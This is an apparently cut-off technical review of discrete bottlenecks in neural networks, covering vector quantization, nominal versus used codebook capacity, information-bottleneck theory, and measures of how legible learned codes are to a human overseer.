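# How the size of a discrete bottleneck affects task performance and human legibility

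## What a discrete bottleneck is, and how capacity and legibility are measured

A discrete bottleneck is a point in a neural network where information must pass as symbols from a finite set. Most layers pass on long lists of real numbers, which nobody can interpret directly. With a finite set of symbols, a person can at least collect the inputs that produced each symbol, see what they share, and write down a meaning. This makes discrete bottlenecks interesting to an overseer, the person (or model acting for one) who reads the messages to check the system. The designer chooses how many symbols the network can use, and this choice affects both how well the network does its task and how well anyone can follow it.

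*Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016) describes a small example of a discrete bottleneck. Two networks, a sender and a receiver, play a guessing game with two photographs, each showing one of 463 everyday things such as a cat or an apple. The sender gets both photographs, with one marked as the target, and transmits exactly one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver gets the symbol and the photographs in random order, and has to pick the target. The symbols start out meaningless, and the only training signal is whether the receiver picked correctly. After training, every version of the sender and receiver in this basic game succeeded at least 99% of the time.

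The resulting vocabularies were very different, though. With 100 symbols available to each, one sender used 58 and a sender of another design used only two, which seem to have divided the world (noisily) into living and non-living things. An overseer could quickly learn what those two symbols mean, but couldn't use them to distinguish between non-living things, such as a gun and a teapot.

### Vector quantization, step by step

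The sender in the game scores all its symbols and samples one. A more common way to build a discrete bottleneck is vector quantization (VQ), in the form that van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu (2017), in *Neural Discrete Representation Learning*, gave it. Their model, the VQ-VAE, has three parts. An encoder network turns the input $x$ into a vector $z_e(x)$ of $D$ numbers. A codebook holds $K$ learned vectors $e_1, \dots, e_K$ of the same length. The model finds the codebook vector nearest to the encoder's output and passes that one on to a decoder network, which has to rebuild the input from it:

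$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z_e(x) - e_j \rVert_2, \qquad z_q(x) = e_k$$

A code is one entry of the codebook, that is, the number $k$ together with its vector. Suppose $D=2$ and the codebook holds $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. An encoder output of $(0.9, 0.2)$ lies nearest to the second code, so the decoder receives exactly $(1,0)$, and the leftover $(-0.1, 0.2)$ is gone. Every input whose vector lands in the same neighbourhood looks identical from there on. (Later designs such as finite scalar quantization, which rounds each coordinate to a few fixed levels, do without a learned codebook.)

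A small change in the encoder's output usually leaves the nearest code unchanged, so the gradient through the nearest-neighbour step is zero almost everywhere and the encoder learns nothing. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) credits to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton. The network applies the discrete step on the forward pass but treats it as the identity function on the backward pass. In the VQ-VAE, this means copying the gradient at the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output. This estimate is biased because it is the gradient of a function the network did not compute, but *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) notes that it works anyway.

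The copied gradient skips the codebook, so the codes need a training signal of their own. Written as a quantity to minimise, the full loss is

$$L = -\log p(x \mid z_q(x)) + \lVert \mathrm{sg}[z_e(x)] - e \rVert_2^2 + \beta\, \lVert z_e(x) - \mathrm{sg}[e] \rVert_2^2$$

where $e$ is the chosen code and $\mathrm{sg}$ ("stop-gradient") tells the training procedure to treat what is inside the brackets as a constant. The first term is the reconstruction loss, which trains the decoder and, through the copied gradient, the encoder. The second, the codebook loss, drags the chosen code towards the encoder's vector. The third is the commitment loss. It pulls the encoder's vector towards the chosen code, because otherwise the encoder's outputs can keep growing while the codes trail behind. Van den Oord and colleagues set $\beta = 0.25$ and saw no real difference anywhere between 0.1 and 2.0.

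This loss does not reward codes for being meaningful to people, so any legibility is a by-product of compression and is not guaranteed.

The codebook loss also updates only the code nearest to the encoder's output. A code that is never nearest is never updated, and can stay unused permanently. Researchers call the general problem codebook collapse, and *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization* (2026) notes that it can be particularly bad in large codebooks. The network can therefore use far fewer codes than the designer specified.

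### Nominal and used capacity

Two numbers determine the size of a discrete bottleneck. The codebook size $K$ is the number of different codes available, and the message length $n$ is the number of codes the network uses to describe one input or one step. The nominal capacity, which is the most bits a message could carry, is $n \log_2 K$. In one experiment, van den Oord and colleagues compressed whole frames from a 3D game environment into three codes with $K = 512$, or $3 \times 9 = 27$ bits per frame. The reconstructions largely kept the room layout and nearby walls, but the decoder made up the textures.

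Used capacity is the entropy of the messages the network sends, $H(Z) = -\sum_z p(z) \log_2 p(z)$, and it cannot exceed the nominal capacity. For individual codes, people usually report the perplexity, $2^{H}$, as the effective number of codes. The perplexity is $K$ if the network uses all $K$ codes equally often, and close to 1 if it uses the same code nearly every time.

*Decoupled Residual Quantization for Robust Semantic IDs in Recommendation* (2026) gives an example of a codebook that is mostly unused. Its models label each item in a catalogue with a short series of codes, each chosen from 4,096 options (12 bits). One model used only 512 codes in its first codebook, with a perplexity of 481, or 8.9 bits. Another model in the same comparison used all 4,096, with a perplexity of 3,872.

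A count of the codes in use doesn't show how evenly they are used. *Enhancing Vector Quantization with Distributional Matching* (2025) constructs two cases in which every code is used. The perplexity is 10.00 in one and 1.02 in the other, where a single code is used almost every time.

Idle codes also distort comparisons between codebook sizes. In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained codebooks of five sizes on the internal activations of RoBERTa, a language model they had tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The bits in this table follow from their values of $K$ and perplexity.

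| Codebook size K | Nominal bits per code | Perplexity | Used bits per code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.6 | 30 | 4.9 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 50 | 5.6 |
| 400 | 8.6 | 139 | 7.1 |
| 800 | 9.6 | 168 | 7.4 |
| 1,200 | 10.2 | 185 | 7.5 |

From top to bottom, $K$ grows 24-fold, but the effective number of codes grows only about sixfold, and most of that growth occurs by $K = 400$. Comparing a "small" codebook with a "large" one by $K$ alone could therefore mean comparing two bottlenecks of nearly the same width.

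Perplexity describes single codes, and when the codes in a message predict one another, the message carries less than $n$ times the per-code entropy. Perplexity also does not measure what the codes mean. *DES-JEPA* (2026), which models event sequences with 768 codes and a perplexity of about 500, warns that the high figure shows broad use of the codebook, not that anyone can decode each code uniquely.

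### What a reader has to pay

$K$ and $n$ create different kinds of work for a person reading the codes. The effort of learning the dictionary is proportional to $K$, or to the number of codes actually in use. The reader has to learn it once per trained model, and again after retraining, because code 137 need not mean the same thing from one training run to the next. Reading the messages takes effort proportional to $n$ on every input.

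At a fixed capacity, using fewer codes per message requires a much larger dictionary. In the 27-bit frames, each of the three positions had its own codebook, so a reader would need a dictionary of $3 \times 512 = 1{,}536$ entries and would read three codes per frame. A single code carrying the same 27 bits would need a dictionary of about 134 million entries. With 27 yes-or-no codes, the dictionary would shrink to 54 entries, two for each position, but the reader would have to read 27 codes per frame. Messages also grow long in speech, where one of van den Oord and colleagues' models, with a codebook of 128 codes, produces 25 codes per second, or 90,000 for an hour of talk.

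That arithmetic assumes a code means the same thing wherever it appears, but van den Oord and colleagues point out in a footnote that the encoder and decoder could make each code's meaning depend on the codes before it. If the meaning depends only on the code immediately before, a reader of the 128-code speech model might need a dictionary of up to $128^2 = 16{,}384$ entries.

### Legible to whom, and about what

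Legibility here means how well a stated reader can tell from a code what it stands for and what will follow from it. The definition has to include the reader because the same text can be clear to one person and not to another. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) defines legibility by whether a human with the same language abilities as the user can follow the text a language model writes before answering. On its 0-to-4 scale, reasoning in a language other than the user's scores 0, even if a translator would find it clear. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all report evidence on legibility but define it differently, so their figures are not comparable.

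Legibility depends on the question as much as on the reader. The two-symbol sender is fairly legible to someone who wants to know whether the target is alive, but not to someone who wants to know which animal it is. An overseer usually wants to know what the system will do next, and may not be able to work that out from a dictionary that describes the inputs for each symbol.

### Measuring legibility

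The easiest measure to compute is purity against known labels. Researchers take inputs that people have already sorted into categories, find the most common category for each code, and calculate the share of inputs that belong to their code's most common category. In the guessing game, with 20 broad categories such as weapons and mammals, the 58-symbol sender reached 46% and the two-symbol senders about 20%. Van den Oord and colleagues used a similar measure when they assigned each of the 128 speech codes to its most likely phoneme, out of 41. These assignments were right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for a random code.

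Low purity is a sign of merging, where one code stands for several unrelated things because there are too few codes. But a codebook with a separate code for every input scores 100%, so larger codebooks tend to look purer whether or not they are easier to read. The opposite of merging is fragmentation, where one idea is spread over several codes because there are too many. Fragmentation can be detected by measuring the share of a category that goes to its most common code. Speech researchers call this share cluster purity, and *HuBERT* (2021), which introduced a widely used speech model, notes that it typically falls as the number of units grows.

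*Multilingual Multi-Speaker Unit Vocoders* (2026) shows both effects in systems that rebuild speech from discrete units. For Tamil, going from 500 units to 10,000 raised phoneme purity from 0.303 to 0.474 and cut cluster purity from 0.140 to 0.055. The rebuilt speech also became easier to understand. At 10,000 units, though, the most common unit for a phoneme covers only about one in eighteen of its occurrences. Some of the extra units may mark real differences in how speakers pronounce a phoneme, and cluster purity cannot separate these useful distinctions from duplicates.

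A single codebook can have both merging and fragmentation. *OpenGaFF* (2026) inspects entries from LangSplatV2, a rival system for labelling 3D scenes, and finds one that responds to a red apple, a green apple and bits of the background, and two others that both respond to the same green toy chair. A competitor picked these few entries, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is, but they do show that adding or removing codes won't necessarily fix it.

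Purity also depends on choosing the right labels. A second approach checks consistency without needing a label for everything. It tests whether inputs that share a code have something in common, and whether the code stays the same when only irrelevant details change. *How agents see things* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2018) replicated the guessing game and exposed a problem that purity scores had not shown. Given random noise instead of photographs, the trained pairs still succeeded 95% of the time (guessing gives 50%), so their symbols did not have to track objects such as cats or apples. The sender's representations of two avocado photographs were dissimilar, while those of a cabin in a field and a telephone were close together. The paper used 100 symbols but reports the same patterns with anything from 2 to 1,000, so a better choice of $K$ would not have helped.

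Bouchacourt and Baroni also swapped which noise image was the target, and the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs. They think this suggests that the symbols express a comparison between the two images rather than a property of either. That seems plausible, although a sender that described each noise image separately would also switch symbols often. The success on noise is stronger evidence than the switching.

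A consistent code can still mislead readers, because it may be consistent about a property they haven't considered. Garg and colleagues' codebook assigns the word "entertainment" to code 137 in a negative review and to code 73 in a positive one, and 97% of the words assigned to code 73 come from positive reviews. Someone who labeled code 73 "entertainment" after seeing a few examples would miss that it mainly encodes positive sentiment.

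It is therefore worth testing whether blind readers, who see the code or a display of what it stands for but not the input, can predict the answer. Garg and colleagues showed 14 annotators word clouds for 19 film reviews, each made from the words that share a code with the review's most influential word. The annotators guessed the model's classification correctly 78% of the time, against 54% with word clouds from an older clustering method. Lazaridou and colleagues ran a similar test after tying their symbols to ordinary English nouns, and people picked the right picture 68% of the time. Prediction tests are the closest of the measures to what an overseer does. However, both tests were two-way choices, where guessing already gets 50%, and a reader can call a review positive from a cloud of cheerful words without knowing what else the code does.

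The remaining approach is to intervene by swapping or removing a code and checking whether the output changes as the dictionary would predict. Garg and colleagues removed the direction of the most influential word's code from the model's representation of the whole review, then tested how well a small classifier could still recover the sentiment. Accuracy fell from 88% to 6%. It fell only to 82% when they removed a random direction and to 62% when they removed another code from the same codebook, so the effect is specific to the code. A classifier that had merely lost the information should score near 50% on a two-way question, so 6% means that the removal flipped the answer.

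An intervention shows that a code matters, but not that the reader's interpretation of it is right. Across the five codebooks in the table above, accuracy after removal stayed between 6% and 12% with no clear trend, so the test also barely distinguishes 50 codes from 1,200, a difference a reader would notice.

### Side paths

All of these measures cover only information that passes through the codes. Many systems also have a side path, a route by which information reaches the output without passing through the codes. *Probing the Latent World* (2026) argues for discrete bottlenecks because the sequence of symbols is "a complete record of what passed through the bottleneck". That is true, but the record doesn't include information that took a side path.

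In the guessing game, the receiver sees both photographs as well as the sender's message. It only needs enough information from the sender to choose between them, so two symbols suffice. In van den Oord and colleagues' speech model, the decoder gets the speaker's identity as a separate input, which leaves the codes free to carry the words. Garg and colleagues give their decoder the encoder's outputs from before quantization as well as the codes, to keep low-level detail out of the codebook. This seems to have worked, since the codes were more distinct from one another than in a version without the side path in eight of nine configurations. However, the side path also makes the codes a less complete record of the information the decoder receives.

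Even a bottleneck without side paths can leave things out, because a code may contain a conclusion but not the reasoning the encoder used to reach it. Emmons and colleagues score whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output. They call this coverage and score it separately from legibility, and a message can do well on one and badly on the other.

Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, directly test for side paths. They study image classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "blond hair", and then compute the answer from those concepts plus an unlabelled extra channel. They run each model twice, once normally and once with the extra channel cut off from the input, and count how often the two answers agree. For models trained only for accuracy, the two answers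 did not often agree, even on a task where the concepts contained all the information the model needed.

Successful interventions do not rule this out. If someone corrects a wrong concept and the answer improves, the model was using the concept, but it may have been using the side path heavily as well. Debot and Marra propose penalising disagreement between the two runs during training. For one simple face classifier, this lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75%, while the weight on the unlabelled channel dropped sharply. The loss is much larger when the last step of the model is too simple for the task, such as a linear layer that has to compute "exactly one of these two". The model then needs the side path to get the answer right, and cutting it off removes most of the accuracy.

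## What information theory proves about capacity, and what it leaves out

Information theory sets exact limits on how well a network can do its task through a bottleneck of a given size. There are no comparable limits for legibility, and a small example shows why.

Suppose a network receives a picture of a single shape. The shape is a circle, square, triangle or star, and it is red, yellow, green or blue, so there are 16 possible pictures, all equally likely. An encoder turns each picture into a message, and a decoder has to name the shape, but not its colour, from the message alone.

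### Entropy, mutual information and the least capacity a task needs

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. The picture $X$ has an entropy of 4 bits, since four yes-or-no questions are enough to single out one of 16 equally likely pictures. The shape $Y$ has an entropy of 2 bits.

Mutual information measures how much one variable reveals about another:

$$I(X;Z) = H(X) - H(X \mid Z)$$

Here $H(X \mid Z)$ is the average uncertainty about the picture that remains after reading the message $Z$. If the encoder sends one code per shape, four colours remain possible, so $H(X \mid Z)$ is 2 bits and the complexity of the messages, $I(X;Z)$, is $4 - 2 = 2$ bits.

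Complexity also equals $H(Z) - H(Z \mid X)$, where $H(Z \mid X)$ is the randomness the encoder adds. It is zero if a given picture always gets the same message, as in vector quantization, and it is never negative. There are $K^n$ possible messages, and their entropy is highest when they are all equally common. Therefore

$$I(X;Z) \le H(Z) \le n \log_2 K$$

Complexity is at most the used capacity, which is at most the nominal capacity. A designer therefore sets an upper limit on complexity by choosing $K$ and $n$. However, a large codebook can still produce messages of low complexity.

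The rate-distortion function gives the lowest complexity that a given level of accuracy requires. It needs a distortion $d$, which is a number for how bad each possible output is for each input, and an average distortion $D$ that the designer is willing to accept:

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x} \mid x)\,:\; \mathbb{E}[d(X,\hat{X})] \le D} I(X;\hat{X})$$

Claude Shannon proved that no encoder and decoder can achieve an average distortion of $D$ with fewer than $R(D)$ bits per input, and that encoding enough inputs together can bring the rate as close to this limit as desired. If the distortion for the shapes is 1 for a wrong name and 0 for a right one, then $R(D) = 2 - h(D) - D \log_2 3$ for $D$ up to 3/4, where $h(D)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $D$. Naming every shape correctly takes 2 bits per shape, and naming half of them correctly takes 0.21.

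A codebook that encodes each picture separately can't get near 0.21 bits. *Finite Block Length Rate-Distortion Theory for the Bernoulli Source with Hamming Distortion* (Krishnamachari, 2026) illustrates the problem with two fair coin flips described by a single bit. A natural code records the first flip, and the decoder outputs that result twice. This code uses half a bit per flip and gets a quarter of the flips wrong, whereas the limit at that error rate, $R(0.25) = 1 - h(0.25)$, is 0.189 bits per flip. Krishnamachari shows that no other one-bit code for two flips does better. The excess over the limit shrinks only with the square root of the number of flips encoded together.

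With two codes and one picture encoded at a time, getting half the shapes right takes at least 0.81 bits, about four times the limit. Encoding many pictures at once reduces this penalty, but each code then stands for a whole batch of pictures, and it is hard to see what a person could write for it in the dictionary. The penalty is therefore hard to avoid in a bottleneck that people are supposed to read.

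### The information bottleneck and its deterministic form

Rate-distortion theory needs a distortion for every pair of input and output. The information bottleneck, which Tishby, Pereira and Bialek introduced in 1999, uses information about the correct answer instead. Strouse and Schwab (2016), in *The deterministic information bottleneck*, write the objective as

$$\min_{p(z \mid x)} \; I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

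The first term is complexity, the second is the message's information about the answer, and $\beta$ sets how much complexity each bit of that information offsets. *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations* (2017) calls a message sufficient if it contains all the input's information about the answer, and minimal if no sufficient message has lower complexity. A message with one code per shape meets both conditions, while one with a code per picture is sufficient but not minimal, because half of its 4 bits describe the colour.

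In the shapes example, the designer can't use $\beta$ to choose every compromise between compression and accuracy, though in principle $\beta$ allows this. A message can't contain more information about the shape than about the picture, so $I(X;Z) \ge I(Z;Y)$ and the objective is at least $(1-\beta)\,I(Z;Y)$. The encoder does best by sending nothing if $\beta$ is below 1, and by sending all 2 bits about the shape if $\beta$ is above 1. At exactly 1, every way of grouping whole shapes ties at zero, so no value of $\beta$ singles out a message with two codes.

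*Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) proves this more generally. Whenever the answer is a function of the input, every grouping of the answers lies on the optimal trade-off curve. Many classification datasets meet this condition because each input has exactly one correct label, so a designer who wants a coarse message has to set $K$ directly or change the objective.

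Setting $K$ limits the number of clusters, whereas the original information bottleneck method limits the information in the message, as *Hard Clusters Maximize Mutual Information* (2016) points out. The paper also proves that if the number of clusters is fixed and the aim is to maximise $I(Z;Y)$, at least one optimal encoder is deterministic. A designer can therefore, in principle, always send the same code for the same input without lowering the maximum achievable $I(Z;Y)$.

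The difference between limiting information and limiting the number of codes matters to a reader because of synonyms. Suppose there are eight codes, two for each shape, and the encoder flips a coin to choose between them. The coin flip reveals nothing about the picture, so $I(X;Z)$ is still 2 bits and the information bottleneck scores this codebook the same as one with four codes. But a reader has twice as many codes to learn, and may waste time looking for a difference between the two codes for "circle".

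Strouse and Schwab's deterministic information bottleneck replaces complexity with used capacity:

$$\min_{p(z \mid x)} \; H(Z) - \beta\, I(Z;Y)$$

The two objectives differ by $H(Z \mid X)$, the encoder's randomness. The coin-flipping codebook has $H(Z) = 3$ bits, so it now scores one bit worse than the codebook with four codes. Strouse and Schwab also derive a rule that the best encoder follows, which assigns an input $x$ to the code

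$$f(x) = \arg\max_z \big( \log q(z) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\,p(y \mid x) \,\|\, q(y \mid z)\,] \big)$$

where $q(z)$ is how common the code is. The second part is a penalty for the mismatch between the answers that the input implies and those that the code implies. Two synonyms for "circle" have the same mismatch, namely none, so every circle goes to whichever is more common. The other falls out of use, and under their algorithm an unused code never comes back. This gets rid of the duplicates.

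Standard VQ-VAE training has no such effect, even though its loss is closely related. Wu and Flierl (2018), in *Variational Information Bottleneck on Vector Quantized Autoencoders*, derive that loss from an approximate version of the deterministic objective, which replaces $H(Z)$ with an upper bound, $-\sum_z p(z) \log_2 r(z)$, where $r(z)$ is an assumed frequency for each code. The usual assumption is that all $K$ codes are equally common. The bound then equals $\log_2 K$ however many codes the network uses, and this constant drops out of the loss. Codebook collapse may still leave some codes unused, but the loss does not reward leaving them unused.

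Amjad and Geiger (2018), in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle*, identify another reason to set $K$ directly. In a deterministic network with continuous inputs and common activation functions, $I(X;Z)$ is infinite for almost every setting of the weights, so it can't serve as an objective to minimise. A finite codebook limits $I(X;Z)$ to at most $n \log_2 K$. On a finite training set, however, $I(X;Z)$ then changes only when an input moves from one code to another, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The straight-through estimator is used to get around this same difficulty.

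### What happens to the loss as the codebook grows

In *Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning*, Vuong (2025) proves that the best achievable loss never rises as the codebook size $K$ increases. The proof takes the best codebook of size $K$ and adds a code used only for the input it handles worst. The decoder maps this code to the right answer, and no other input is affected, so the best loss with $K+1$ codes is no higher than with $K$.

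Vuong also states that the best loss goes to zero as $K$ grows without limit. The proof doesn't fully establish this, because if inputs are continuous, a single input has probability zero and giving it a private code doesn't change the average loss. The conclusion still holds in ordinary cases. With finitely many inputs, the loss reaches zero by the time each has its own code. If the answers fill a bounded region and the loss is continuous, adding codes can cover the region ever more finely, so the loss approaches zero.

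The result applies to the best possible encoder and decoder, with unlimited capacity and data. It also assumes that each input has one correct answer. With noisy labels, the loss would level off above zero.

With limited data, Vuong bounds part of the gap between the loss on the $N$ training examples and the loss on new ones. The part in question comes from inputs that get a code other than the one whose decoded answer would be closest. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this part of the gap is at most

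$$L K\, \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\delta) + \log |\mathcal{F}|} + 1}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $L$ is the largest possible loss and $|\mathcal{F}|$ is the number of encoders that training could produce. To keep the bound the same with ten times as many codes, the designer needs a hundred times as many examples. Vuong concludes that larger codebooks demand more data, but an upper bound on the gap only shows that this many examples are enough. Fewer might do. The bound also requires a loss that is a bounded metric, which excludes cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers.

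In one of Vuong's image-classification tests, accuracy on unfamiliar image styles averaged 88.2% with four codes per class, 88.7% with eight or 16, and 88.4% with 32. Even a real drop at 32 would not contradict the theorem, because training isn't guaranteed to find the best codebook. The drop is small compared with the variation between training runs, so it's weak evidence that accuracy peaks at eight or 16 codes.

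Binucci and Banelli (2026), in *Information Bottleneck Meets Quantization*, give a rate at which the error falls. They consider $d$ features with a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution and a single code of $R = \log_2 K$ bits for all of them. The squared error in the features is then roughly proportional to

$$2^{-2R/d} = K^{-2/d}$$

Doubling the codebook halves the error when there are two features, but reduces it by less than 6% when there are 24, one of the sizes used in the simulations. Halving the error with 24 features takes 4,096 times as many codes. This is a strong reason to describe a complicated input with several codes instead of one code from a huge codebook.

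The formula is an approximation that assumes a high rate, meaning a codebook large enough for each code to cover only a small region. Binucci and Banelli say it is inaccurate at low rates, where a learned quantizer slightly outperformed the design based on it in their simulations with Gaussian data. Most codebooks that a person could learn have low rates.

They mainly recommend that a designer with a fixed number of bits maximise $I(Z;Y)$ alone and drop the complexity term, $I(X;Z)$. They note that $I(X;Z)$ does not match the number of bits available, and that keeping the term can leave some of those bits unused. This makes sense if leaving bits unused has no benefit. But an overseer who has to learn a dictionary of the codes has less to learn when some go unused, and an objective without the complexity term does not reward the network for leaving any unused.

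### Four shapes and four colours, worked through

The shapes example is small enough that we can count every codebook. Here, a codebook is a way of sorting the 16 pictures into groups, one group per code. Two codebooks count as the same if they differ only in which code goes with which group.

With $K = 2$, the decoder gives one answer for each code, so it can name only two of the four shapes, and the best possible accuracy is 50%. In this simplest form of merging, there are seven ways to sort four whole shapes into two groups. Four of them put one shape by itself, three make two pairs, and all seven reach 50%. For example, if code 1 means "circle or square" and code 2 means "triangle or star", the decoder might answer "circle" and "triangle" and be right half the time.

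An encoder can reach 50% accuracy without giving all objects of the same shape the same code. It is enough to give all the circles one code and all the triangles the other. The squares and stars can get either code, so red squares might share a code with the circles and blue squares with the triangles. Of the 1,351 codebooks that reach 50%, only seven give each shape a single code.

Mutual information is a stricter criterion than accuracy. The three pairings each carry 1 bit about the shape, the four codebooks that separate one shape from the rest carry 0.81 bits, and any codebook that splits a shape carries less than 1 bit. Maximising $I(Z;Y)$ therefore leaves only the three pairings, although a reader may well find "circle" and "anything else" easier to remember than two pairs of shapes.

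With $K = 4$, the best accuracy is 100%. Reaching it requires at least one code for each shape, and no code can represent two shapes. Since there are only four codes, each must represent exactly one shape. This is the only size at which the task forces a legible codebook.

With $K = 8$, the network has 3 bits of nominal capacity for a task that needs 2. Suppose each shape gets two codes. The encoder can then divide each shape's four colours between its two codes in seven ways. It can make this choice separately for each of the four shapes, so there are $7^4 = 2{,}401$ codebooks, all with perfect accuracy. Only seven of them split the colours the same way for every shape. This table shows one codebook of each kind.

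| Shape | Consistent split | Inconsistent split |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | red, yellow / green, blue | red, yellow / green, blue |
| Square | red, yellow / green, blue | red, green / yellow, blue |
| Triangle | red, yellow / green, blue | red, blue / yellow, green |
| Star | red, yellow / green, blue | red, green / yellow, blue |

A reader can learn the consistent codebook as four shapes and one rule about colours, but the inconsistent codebook requires a separate colour rule for nearly every shape. Someone who studied only the circle codes would conclude from either codebook that the codes separate red and yellow from green and blue. In the inconsistent codebook, that conclusion would be wrong for the other three shapes.

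Both codebooks name every shape correctly and have $H(Z) = I(X;Z) = 3$ bits and $I(Z;Y) = 2$ bits. The task determines how the network uses the 2 bits it needs but doesn't constrain the third, so an overseer can't infer from good performance that the spare capacity has a sensible meaning.

The odds of 7 in 2,401 are for a perfect codebook drawn at random. Networks tend to give similar inputs similar vectors, so if yellow looks more like red than like blue, training may be much more likely than a random draw to produce the consistent split in the table. That tendency comes from the network and the data, not from the task. The random odds also fall quickly as shapes are added. With ten shapes and the same four colours, only one perfect codebook in about 40 million splits the colours consistently.

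Penalizing used capacity would help here by removing the spare codes. If the encoder must use two codes per shape, though, the penalty does not favour consistent splits over inconsistent ones. The lowest-penalty option is to give one colour its own code and group the other three under the second code. There are 256 such codebooks, all with the same score, and only four of them single out the same colour for every shape.

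### Scrambled messages

Let $\pi$ be any one-to-one map from messages to messages, and suppose the network sends $\pi(Z)$ instead of $Z$. For every picture, the new message $\pi(z)$ is as likely as the old message $z$ was. The sums that define $H(Z)$, $I(X;Z)$ and $I(Z;Y)$ therefore contain the same terms in a different order, so their values don't change. The decoder can undo $\pi$ before it answers, so accuracy and distortion don't change either. Any objective made up only of these quantities therefore has the same value for the original messages and the scrambled ones.

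If each message is a single code, the scrambling only renumbers the codes, and the reader needs a new dictionary of the same size. Scrambling does much more damage to longer messages. Suppose the network has to report shape and colour using two codes with $K = 4$. In the obvious scheme, one position gives the shape and the other gives the colour, so the reader needs a dictionary of only eight entries. There are 1,152 schemes like this, because either position can hold the shape and there are 24 ways to number the four values in each position.

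There are about 21 trillion ways to assign 16 messages to 16 pictures, and only about one in 18 billion uses one code for shape and the other for colour. In a typical assignment, the reader can't interpret the first code without the second and has to memorise all 16 messages whole. All of these assignments have the same complexity and use the same capacity. They also have the same perplexity at each position, because every message is equally common and therefore every code is too.

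Making the messages simpler in the information-theoretic sense does not solve this. A single code with $K = 2$ that divides the 16 pictures into two groups of eight has a complexity of only 1 bit. There are 6,435 such divisions. One is "circles and squares" against the rest, but thousands are arbitrary lists with no shorter description. A reader could check a list of eight pictures by hand, which is an advantage of a small codebook. But with millions of possible pictures, a single bit could stand for a division that nobody could write down.

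*Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck* (2019) notes that the standard objective also stays the same when the scrambling is applied to the inputs $X$ instead of the messages. For example, the inconsistent codebook in the table is the consistent one with the colours relabelled separately for each shape.

The paper's remedy is a term that penalises features for being sensitive to small changes in the input. The term depends on which inputs are close together, so it penalises an encoder that gives neighbouring inputs unrelated messages. However, its value still does not change under one-to-one transformations of the representation, a property the paper considers essential, so it does not prevent scrambled messages.

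Amjad and Geiger raise the same objection to the information bottleneck as a training objective. They want a representation to be informative, compressed, robust to small changes, and simple to decode, and they argue that the objective captures only the first two. They also observe that what counts as simple depends on what processes the representation. In their case that is the rest of a neural network, which may easily use a code that a person can't understand.

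In practice, some scramblings are harder for a network to implement than others, and some trained codebooks are fairly readable. The argument shows only that low complexity doesn't explain this readability, so something else must favour readable messages. It could be the network's architecture, similarities in the data, or an extra term in the objective that rewards messages whose meaning a listener can recover. Amjad and Geiger suggest that designing such terms directly may be better than repairing the information bottleneck.

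### A claimed limit on explanations

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, attempts to link explanations to rate-distortion theory directly. Rao's measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes a function. An explanation of a model $f$ is a simpler function that approximates it, and $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is the length of the shortest program whose error is at most $\delta$. The claimed bound is

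$$\kappa_f(\delta) \ge R_f(\delta) - O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ is a constant that does not depend on the model. Rao describes $R_f(\delta)$ as the number of bits needed to represent $f$ with distortion at most $\delta$. If this were Shannon's rate for the model's outputs, the bound would be very useful. A designer could measure the information passing through a bottleneck and know how long any accurate explanation has to be.

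A model that copies its input to its output refutes that version. If the input is 1,000 random bits, describing the output without error takes 1,000 bits, so $R_f(0) = 1{,}000$. But the very short program "return the input" explains the model perfectly. The program stays the same length for a million bits, so no constant can make the bound hold. The model also refutes a step in the proof of a neighbouring theorem, which states that a function's output can't reveal more bits about its input than there are in its shortest program. The mistake is to treat the bits needed to describe the outputs as bits needed to describe the rule that produces them.

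$R_f(\delta)$ can also mean the length of the shortest description of any function close enough to $f$. The bound is then true, but it adds little to the definition of $\kappa_f(\delta)$, and measuring a bottleneck's capacity would not help calculate it.

Rao's complexity gap theorem proves that if an explanation can be written as a program sufficiently shorter than the model's shortest program, the explanation and the model must disagree on at least one input. Otherwise the explanation's program would be a shorter program for the model. The theorem doesn't establish how many inputs they disagree on or whether those inputs matter, so an explanation that is wrong about one picture in a billion would satisfy it.

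Random functions with a yes-or-no answer are hard to explain, but an explanation about a fifth as long as the full table of answers can already get the error down to a quarter of inputs. The table is a long run of fair coin flips, and in rate-distortion theory $R(0.25)$ for coin flips is 0.189 bits per flip. With half the table's length, an error of about 11% is possible. Rao's stronger claim, that an explanation must be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs unless its program is nearly as long as the table, is therefore too pessimistic.

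None of these results involves human readers. Rao defines a function as interpretable if the length of its shortest program is below some threshold, and says the threshold represents a person's cognitive capacity, but offers no evidence that program length predicts what people understand.

Program length reflects some of the scrambling that mutual information misses. It takes about 44 bits to specify an arbitrary assignment of 16 messages to the 16 pictures, but only about 10 to specify one that keeps shape and colour separate. This is part of the appeal of minimum description length, which counts the bits in both the dictionary and the messages. But a short program is not always easy to follow. A program of only a few thousand bits, including a 128-bit key, can encrypt millions of messages. A telephone directory with 10,000 entries takes far more bits to write down but is easy to use.

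## Experiments on codebook size in image, speech and game-playing models

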